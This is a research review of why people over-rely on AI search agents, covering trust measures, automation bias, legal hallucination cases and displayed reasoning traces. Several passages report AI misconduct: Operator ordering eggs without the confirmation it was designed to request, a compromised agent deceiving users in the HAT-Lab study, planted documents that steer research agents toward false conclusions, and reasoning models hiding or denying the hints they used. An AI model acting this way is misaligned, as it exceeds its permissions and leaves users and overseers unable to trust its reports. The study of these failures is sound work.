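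A trust questionnaire can miss changes in how people use advice. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, but highlighting raised the rate of switching to correct advice by nine points.

In that experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its correct advice and less likely to resist its wrong advice. A trust score can therefore help explain why someone follows an agent, but it can't separate well-placed reliance from over-reliance, because it doesn't show which answers were right. Raees and Papangelis add that people may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

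### Long reports

These measures assume a single answer that a person accepts or rejects, but a search agent may return a ten-page report with a wrong deadline on page six. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often adopt part of such output and discard the rest. They suggest scoring acceptance for each component and comparing what the user writes before and after seeing the AI's text. In the passenger's case, a researcher could plant several errors in a report on her rights, ask her to write to the airline, and count how many of the errors appear in her letter.

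The planted errors should resemble those that agents make. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in cited research reports into hallucinations, reliance on uncited input, uncited output and insufficient citations. In one system, AI-Q, it traces 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the component that coordinates the others. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. A test that plants only invented facts would therefore leave out a large share of the errors agents make.

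Researchers can also let the agent make the mistake itself. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting false conclusions, gave them to research agents, and counted how many of the resulting reports endorsed those conclusions. They were testing the agents, but the faulty reports would also be good for testing people. Such errors would be hard to catch because a reader who opens the citation may find a page that supports the false claim.

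### Actions that can't be undone

When an agent is about to submit a claim, the passenger's approval counts as acceptance. These tests need a copy of the airline's website so that nobody files a real claim for the wrong flight. The basic measure is still the share of wrong actions that people approve, but it counts a mistaken claim the same way whether the passenger cancels it within a minute or discovers it a month later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore lists as useful measurements the delay in detecting an error and the effects and costs that remain after someone has tried to correct it.

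The amount of human review matters too, and the agent's accuracy predicts it poorly. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Results that fit the request but not the person

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the price against the aquarium's website, sees that it matches, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. But the agent has assumed that all the children live in the state, and the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door. The paper calls such a result "task-valid" but not "user-valid". The price would count as correct under an ordinary answer key, and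 the teacher's acceptance would count as appropriate.

A researcher can get round this by giving participants facts that the agent doesn't have, such as where the children live, and scoring the result against those facts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues instead gave 48 people who knew some statistics questions for which experts had produced a range of defensible analyses with conflicting results. They recorded participants' beliefs before and after showing them either a single analysis with an extreme result or several analyses. They treated the weight that people gave to an extreme result as over-reliance. This stretches the term, since someone who believes the only competent analysis they were shown has arguably been misled without being careless. But the method captures influence that a count of errors would miss.

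Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether people achieve their goals, checking days or weeks later if necessary. This would detect the teacher's surcharge. But they define over-reliance as relying on the AI and not getting the desired outcome, which would also include a passenger who relies on the agent, files a valid claim and loses because the airline misplaces the claim. To separate such cases from bad advice, a researcher would still need to know whether the agent's work was right for that passenger.

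## Why people trust search agents too much

A wrong mental model causes harm only when someone acts on it. Suppose the passenger took two flights on Tuesday and her agent prepares a claim for the wrong one. She assumes it compared both flights, as she would have done with the two emails in front of her. She asked once, watched the agent open several pages, and now has a tidy form to approve. To check it, she would have to go back to her inbox, and the agent's last ten answers were fine. She is thinking mostly about whether the claim is ready to send, so she approves it. Each of these steps made her less likely to catch the error. Researchers have studied the steps separately, and mostly with chatbots, coding tools and medical software, so their results apply to search agents only by analogy.

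### Habits carried over from search

In a spring 2023 study reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 participants chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. Some used ordinary web search, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. On the fifth, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down, and accuracy was 47% with the AI tool, compared with 93% with web search.

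On the last task, 30 of the 51 people using the AI tool asked it only one question. Of those 30, 23 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle, most after pasting in the whole question. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate information and chose the right vehicle. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again about a particular car or measurement.

Some search habits are useful, and looking up one car and one measurement at a time, as people do with a search engine, would have protected them here. The trouble seems to arise when people assume the tool has looked up what it writes, and stop making the small queries that used to show them the facts. The four easy tasks probably made this worse, because people are poor at predicting from a model's successes where it will fail, according to research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its error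 rate is a poor guide to how often current agents are wrong. But people still tend to stop searching once they get a summary, UCLA Anderson Review reports, though some of them presumably have what they need.

### When an answer is always available

Searching the internet also leads people to overrate how well they can explain things, according to earlier work cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The paper tested whether AI advice changes the more basic decision of whether to answer at all.

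Their five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult an AI model. The researchers picked details that people rarely describe online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. In all but the first experiment, participants saw wrong answers that the researchers had saved in advance.

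The best-known results come from different parts of this work:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" answers | 44% | 3% | One experiment with 310 people |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Conditions with no money at stake, pooled |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | One experiment with 812 people, no money at stake |

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence together, as if they described the same people. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from only 17% to 1%, perhaps because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

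People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. Small payments helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Those with AI access consulted it less often, raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%, and said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%. People facing the same payments without AI said "I don't know" 41% of the time. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search summaries do.

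Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation. Following it did lead to wrong answers, but it is less clear that the participants were unreasonable to do so, since they had little way of knowing that the AI was nearly always wrong. Those who usually get good answers from AI may have been acting on a habit that works well elsewhere. When the researchers tried the questions on some leading models, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. If people were using one of those models, fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement. Still, the experiments show that people can become much more willing to answer, and much more confident, without knowing any more.

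### Automation bias

Most people in the film experiments had little to rely on besides the AI, but automation bias can also affect people who have the evidence in front of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, explains it as a problem of attention. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about.

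An experiment with mammograms clearly shows people trusting AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists could see the images throughout, yet when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

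Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to prevent overtrust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six invented cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. But the trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Physicians who ignored every flawed suggestion could still have scored lower because they received fewer correct ones.

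The effect looks much smaller in pathology. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate can't be compared directly with the mammogram figures, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. Still, the experts switched to advice that contradicted their own estimate only 67 times, counting both helpful and harmful switches, so they didn't accept everything the AI suggested.

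### Visible work taken as a sign of quality

Users can see from an agent's running commentary that it is busy, and they may conclude that it is being thorough. Researchers call a related effect the "labour illusion". In Buell and Norton's 2011 experiments, people using simulated travel and dating websites valued the service more when they watched it work than when they got the same results instantly. The number of sites the service actually searched did not affect how much they valued it.

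*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a similar effect on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer, which appeared gradually, or show the stored one immediately. The 265 texts shown both ways won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched them appear and 29% when they arrived all at once. Voters also judged the instant versions less complete and more often called them incorrect.

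People may have taken the unfolding text as a sign of effort, or they may just have found it easier to read. Once an answer was unfolding, a longer wait did not detectably improve how people judged it. This is only indirect evidence about over-reliance, because the visitors were choosing which answer they preferred, not acting on a wrong one. Still, it suggests that a product team can make an agent's answers seem more accurate without changing the wording. Reasoning traces may carry a similar risk, since they show more of the work and can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

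### The cost of checking

People may also skip a check because it doesn't seem worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable failure of thinking. People weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing the task themselves, verifying the AI's answer or accepting it unchecked.

A simple version of this calculation multiplies the chance that the agent is wrong by the chance that a check would reveal the error and by the loss that catching it would prevent. If the passenger's claim is worth €400, the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check would catch half of such errors, then checking is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × €400, or €10. She might reasonably decide not to spend half an hour on it. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, the same check is worth €60. But she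 has to estimate that chance, and her estimate depends on how she thinks the agent works. If she believes it compared both flights, she will put the chance of a mix-up near zero, and even a two-minute look at her inbox will seem pointless.

There is good evidence that people are more likely to accept an AI's output when checking or correcting it takes more effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

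Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals a flawed data analysis to review without AI help (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026). Seventy percent caught the mistake of leaving out everyone who hadn't adopted the tool under study, which the text stated openly. Nobody caught another mistake, which showed only if they compared the text with the numbers. The text explained what a negative correlation would mean, but the correlations were close to zero. Checking a search agent's citations takes the same kind of comparison.

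When checking an answer properly takes a lot of effort, people often rely on an easier check, such as whether it sounds right. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some considered it more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Confident wording makes answers more likely to seem reasonable. Other people ask the AI follow-up questions, which feels like checking but relies on the same system that made the mistake. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), users who over-relied sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but then adopted the wrong answer anyway.

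### Attention that fades when errors are rare

Even a careful user may become less careful over time. The data-labelling research found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. People also get worse at spotting targets the longer they keep watch, according to work summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). The user of a reliable agent is in this position because she sees mostly good answers and gets little practice at spotting bad ones.

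Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it. One described checking at first, then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had decided that low-stakes work didn't need a closer look. Others didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

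The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily found errors in its code that made a check fail, but when an error passed the available checks, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some had looked only in a general way, and some saw evidence of the error but misread it. Many of a search agent's mistakes would be similarly hard to notice, since a claim form for the wrong flight looks just like one for the right flight.

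It is less certain how quickly good results make people careless. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-generated labels on ten screens, and the AI's accuracy on the first three did not affect how they handled the other seven. Three screens may be too few to form a habit, or people may judge each item afresh when the task asks them to.

### From "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

People are often suspicious of an unexpected email because they know a stranger may want something from them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that delegating a task to an agent changes this attitude. Like a manager waiting for a job to be finished, the person starts asking whether it is done and stops asking whether it is safe.

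To study this, the researchers built HAT-Lab, a platform on which people work with agents in realistic settings. Each of 303 participants completed three of nine scenarios, which included choosing a job candidate, planning a trip and answering a question through web search. The instructions focused on completing the task. In every scenario, the agent was compromised and worked against the user. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants neutrally whether anything had seemed unusual.

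Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI systems to do tasks correctly, a figure that includes people with only moderate trust. About three-quarters said they often checked AI output, and about as many felt confident that they could spot problems. But Li and colleagues found that among participants who saw only a one-time disclaimer at the start, just 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything odd, and only 2.7% could also explain correctly what had happened.

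Across all the warning conditions, 14.1% noticed something. The paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed a deception, so the lower rates probably treat each task separately. The group sizes in its methods and results also differ. But on any of these counts, most people noticed nothing.

#### Warnings and training

More participants noticed the problem when the warnings were stronger. With a small reminder beside every reply, 20.0% noticed it, and with an alert that interrupted the task until they acknowledged it, 25.0% did. With the alert, 17.2% could explain what was wrong. The alert helped most when the problem was easy to check. It raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search scenario, but only from 7.9% to 15% in trip planning, where checking meant going through the details of an itinerary. The alert appeared when the agent's output was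 suspicious, so a real product would need a way to detect suspicious output.

Participants who saw the stronger warnings but still missed the deception often said afterwards that they trusted agents more. One IT professional said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as proof that someone was looking after them.

Li and colleagues recommend training people with simulated deceptions. In the groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of those who noticed a deception said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't test whether they were. They may not have been, since participants who had described themselves as vigilant beforehand were no better at noticing deceptions than the rest (8.3% against 8.2%).

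### Why expertise helps less than expected

Technical experts in HAT-Lab were slightly less likely than other participants to notice something wrong. With the one-time disclaimer, 6.8% of people with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed, compared with 9.6% of the others, and the gap was in the same direction with both stronger warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output and assumed the agent was working properly. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for them, so it is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection than that it made people more vulnerable.

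Ma and colleagues got more favourable results from a task their 20 professionals did before the review exercise. The professionals had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, with the help of a coding agent. The data didn't record who had left, which was stated in the instructions. Without guidance, the agent would make up a substitute from other columns and then use those same columns to predict it, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless. Experts in data science more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and steered the agent. They scored 51% on how well they understood their own work, compared with 22% for novices.

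Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of it. The researchers report that these participants were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on understanding. Validity averaged 52% for those who left the implementation to the agent and 62% for those who steered it themselves. Experts averaged 59% and novices 50%. With so few participants, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had the circular flaw, including four of the six experts, and none of the 11 noticed it.

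The two studies measured different kinds of expertise. HAT-Lab's experts knew about technology in general, and the problem was in how the agent had worked. Ma and colleagues' experts knew the subject of the task, and their training covered the flaw. A lawyer who specialises in air travel might similarly catch an agent applying the wrong rule but miss that it had picked the wrong flight. Subject knowledge also helped only when the experts used it. Three of the eight in Ma and colleagues' study scored zero on understanding, and the low scorers had left most of the work to the agent. One explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

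### When deferring makes sense

People are often right to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people tend to give advice too little weight, typically moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. Some are wary of AI in particular. In *Bias in the Loop*, people with more negative attitudes towards AI more often changed correct labels, but they were still more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

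In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence that physicians defer to search agents. They built an agent that searches medical texts until it judges that it has enough evidence. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw the agent's answer and sources, and could then change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

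The physicians would have done even better by accepting every answer the agent gave. The paper's counts imply that the agent was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. In 171 cases the physician started with a wrong answer and the agent had the right one, but the physician didn't adopt it in 61 of these. In 48 cases the physician started with the right answer and the agent was wrong, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of these. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did, although the paper's title mentions only "false reliance".

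This doesn't justify accepting everything from a search agent. Chanda and colleagues could tell that their agent was more accurate than the physicians because they had an answer key and the questions were all similar. The passenger doesn't know how accurate her agent is, and its accuracy may vary from one step to the next. She has good reason to follow it on the compensation rules, but she can check the flight herself in seconds.

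## Misuse in court filings, health, news and purchases

"Misuse" here again means over-reliance, not malice. People rarely leave a record of what they thought an AI system was doing when they relied on it. Court cases are an exception, because judges sometimes make lawyers explain how invented rulings got into their filings. In other areas, there may be good evidence of the error but only a guess about the belief behind it.

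### Lawyers who thought they were searching

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was working for a passenger who said a serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline argued that the passenger had sued too late. Schwartz's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), quotes his testimony that he "falsely assumed" ChatGPT "was like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, then to provide supporting cases. ChatGPT made up at least six decisions, with judges' names, quotations and citations.

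Schwartz did check one decision, *Varghese*. He couldn't find it but relied on it anyway. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he recalled thinking. "Maybe it's unpublished." The documents a search engine returns exist, so someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine can assume that a case they can't find is real but hard to access. The colleague who signed the filing had read it only for style.

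Avianca's lawyers then reported that they couldn't find most of the cases, and the court ordered copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it said yes. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, records that Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an opinion.

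Schwartz faced sanctions, so he had an obvious reason to plead ignorance, and Judge Castel didn't accept all of his account. Castel rejected the claim that in early May Schwartz still couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing cases, when the airline, the court and Schwartz himself had already failed to find them. But Schwartz's prompts, which are part of the record, fit his account of how he began, since they include requests one might type into a legal database, such as "Show me more cases."

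A more recent case, from Oregon, involves an ordinary search. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. The lawyer had a policy against using AI for legal research. By his account, his staff found few relevant cases in Westlaw and Lexis, the standard legal databases, and turned to "search engines such as Google and Safari". They found what looked like an analysis of Oregon law, believed its cases were real, and copied citations and some of the wording into the brief. Nobody looked the cases up in Westlaw or Lexis. At least 15 citations were to invented cases, and at least nine quotations appeared nowhere in Oregon case law.

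Opposing counsel emailed the lawyer about the problem in April 2025, but he did nothing until the judges questioned him seven months later. He would have owed at least $16,500 under a formula from an earlier case, which charged $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. The court capped the penalty at $10,000, partly because he had explained in detail what happened and said he had changed his office's procedures.

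The judges accepted his account when setting the penalty, but not necessarily as fact. He could no longer find the source, which may have been an AI summary in Google's results or a web page filled with AI-written text. If his account is right, the office's AI policy failed because the staff didn't realise they were reading AI output. He also reported that asking Google whether the invented cases are real often produces an AI answer that they are, so checking this way would have reassured the staff.

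### Errors without an explanation

In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, to keep prosecuting a child. The prosecutor's written record cited a nonexistent 2024 judgment three times. She said she had meant a real case from 2009. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome, and that they did not set out how it had arisen. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) says the Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. That would resemble the Oregon case, but it is only an inference that she mistook AI text for a search result.

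Consulting firms have made similar errors. The Australian government paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for a report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quote from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund after Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, pointed out the errors, according to Newsday (2025). Region reported that the corrected version says the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations, which leaves it unclear what the original references had supported.

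A year later, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund over another report, this one on universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes wrong sums as well as fake references. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report about AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026).

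Looking up the references or asking the organisations concerned would have exposed many of these errors. We don't know why nobody did so in time. The consultants may have believed the AI had retrieved real sources, or they may have known it could invent them but lacked the time to check. A designer would need a different remedy in each case, because correcting a misunderstanding of the AI would help only in the first.

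### Health questions

Surveys differ on how far people trust AI for health information. In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, about one in six adults said they used chatbots at least monthly for health information or advice. Most adults, including most of those who used AI, were not confident that such information was accurate. Yet in a 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63% rated AI-generated health information as somewhat or very reliable. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since people can call information "somewhat reliable" without being confident that it is accurate. Both surveys are also old, given how quickly people's use of AI is changing, and neither measures how much people rely on the information.

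*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a patient who acted on an answer from ChatGPT. The 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning and stayed for three weeks.

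The doctors didn't have the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know, as a pharmacist probably would have. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have mistaken an answer about chemistry for advice about food, and assumed that ChatGPT knew which he meant.

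### News

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a large test of AI assistants' answers about the news. They found significant problems in 45% of answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The share of false answers may be lower than 45%, because an accurate answer can still have a serious sourcing problem.

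Chatbots did better in an August 2026 test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The testers put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot caught this falsehood, and across the whole test, chatbots challenged false claims more often than search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

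The two tests can't show whether assistants improved in between, because one measured several kinds of fault in news answers and the other measured only one kind, using questions designed to mislead. But the newer test is a reason not to assume people would be safer with a search engine. Someone who searches for a false claim may get pages that repeat it, and has to notice without help that it is false.

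One in five Britons now use AI to access news, according to a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

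These figures come from different people and different questions, so they can't be combined to show that a large share of the public is misinformed. The tests measured what the systems wrote, and nobody recorded whether readers believed it. Readers may also have a good reason not to click, such as having just heard the same thing on the radio.

### Purchases and bookings

The best-documented booking case involves a chatbot that could only give advice. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as a page linked from the answer explained. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

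Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that he could have found the right information on the linked page, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

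Moffatt's assumption is on record, and the tribunal considered it reasonable. He over-relied by the measures used in experiments, but those measures don't determine who was at fault. The passenger with the delayed flight would be in a weaker position if her own search agent misread an airline's policy, because the airline wouldn't have supplied the wrong answer.

An agent that can pay may buy something the user never approved. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested OpenAI's early web agent, Operator, in February 2025. He asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery, expecting to see some options. It ordered a dozen through Instacart for about $31, including fees and a tip. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, and acknowledged that the agent should have done so here.

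Fowler understood the product as the company described it, so teaching him how it worked wouldn't have prevented the purchase. The agent's check failed. Fowler was also a reviewer who was watching for problems and wrote about this one. Someone else who finds an unwanted $31 order on a card statement may just ask for a refund, and then only the shop and the card company would have a record of it.

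### Counting misuse

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who runs the database of rulings, had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He thinks the total is fairly small, "all things considered".

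The decline may be real, but it's too early to be sure. The database covers court decisions, which can come long after the filing. The Oregon lawyer filed his brief in November 2024, and the ruling came about 16 months later. So some of this year's decisions involve AI tools that people used in 2024 or 2025. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, since he depends partly on referrals and targeted searches.

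Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a smaller collection of British cases, is less reassured. When he wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of two or three and expected the technology to fix the problem. By October 2026 he had 100 entries. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64% of them under people representing themselves and 18% under lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, and that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

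Neither collection can show how often misuse happens, because that also requires knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin's 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, but only 0.02% of ten million. The number of such filings is probably large. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

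Courts are also unusually good at exposing this kind of error. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation, and an invented case is easy to prove false, though a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot. Nobody is paid to check a patient's diet or a family's hotel booking this way. The large number of court cases therefore doesn't show that lawyers over-rely on AI more than patients or shoppers do. To estimate a rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings, check every citation and ask the people who wrote them which tools they used.

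## What happens when users see the agent's reasoning

In 2023 ChatGPT gave Steven Schwartz court rulings it had invented, without showing how it produced them. If he had seen that it never searched a legal database, he might not have used them. Many agents now show some of their reasoning, which their makers promote as transparency. In experiments, displayed reasoning often makes people trust an answer more, but much less reliably helps them notice when it is wrong.

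### What products display

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its final answer, from the form in which users see it. A search agent may show its user four kinds of text, which can look similar on a screen.

| Display | When a model writes it | What the passenger might read | What it leaves open |
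|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Before the answer | Pages of text with false starts and second thoughts about her two flights | Whether the answer depended on these steps |
| Summary of the trace | After some or all of the trace | "Checked the delay rules and compared two sources" | What the summary dropped |
| Plan | Before the work starts | "Find the flight, check the rules, fill in the form" | Whether the agent followed it |
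| Post-hoc explanation | After the answer | "You can claim because the airline caused the delay" | Whether these reasons played any part |

Raw reasoning traces come mainly from models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek R1. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts it in a menu that users can open. So users who read an agent's "reasoning" are usually reading what seems to be a summary, and they can't compare it with the raw trace.

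### Why none of it is guaranteed to be faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed trace or explanation reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test it by asking a model a question, then asking it again with an added hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its trace never mentions the expert, the trace has left out something that changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) ran tests of this kind on models trained to reason before answering. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), it found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some models denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using it.

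People give search agents hints without meaning to. If the passenger writes that she thinks the airline owes her €400, the agent may settle on that figure partly because she suggested it, and may cite only the regulator's page for it in its trace.

Reasoning traces can be unfaithful even when the prompt contains no hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and "yes" again when asked whether Y is greater than X. Presumably, something other than the comparison in the trace determined at least one of those answers. The paper also found traces that omitted important parts of a decision but contained nothing false.

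One reason is that developers largely train reasoning models by rewarding traces that end in a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was rewarded for correct answers in the right format, regardless of what its traces contained, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). This encourages a model to write text that helps it reach the right answer, but the text doesn't have to be a valid derivation of that answer, let alone a good explanation for a reader.

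Du and colleagues measured how much each step in a trace mattered. They stopped a model just before a step, let it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference between the two is the step's importance:

importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

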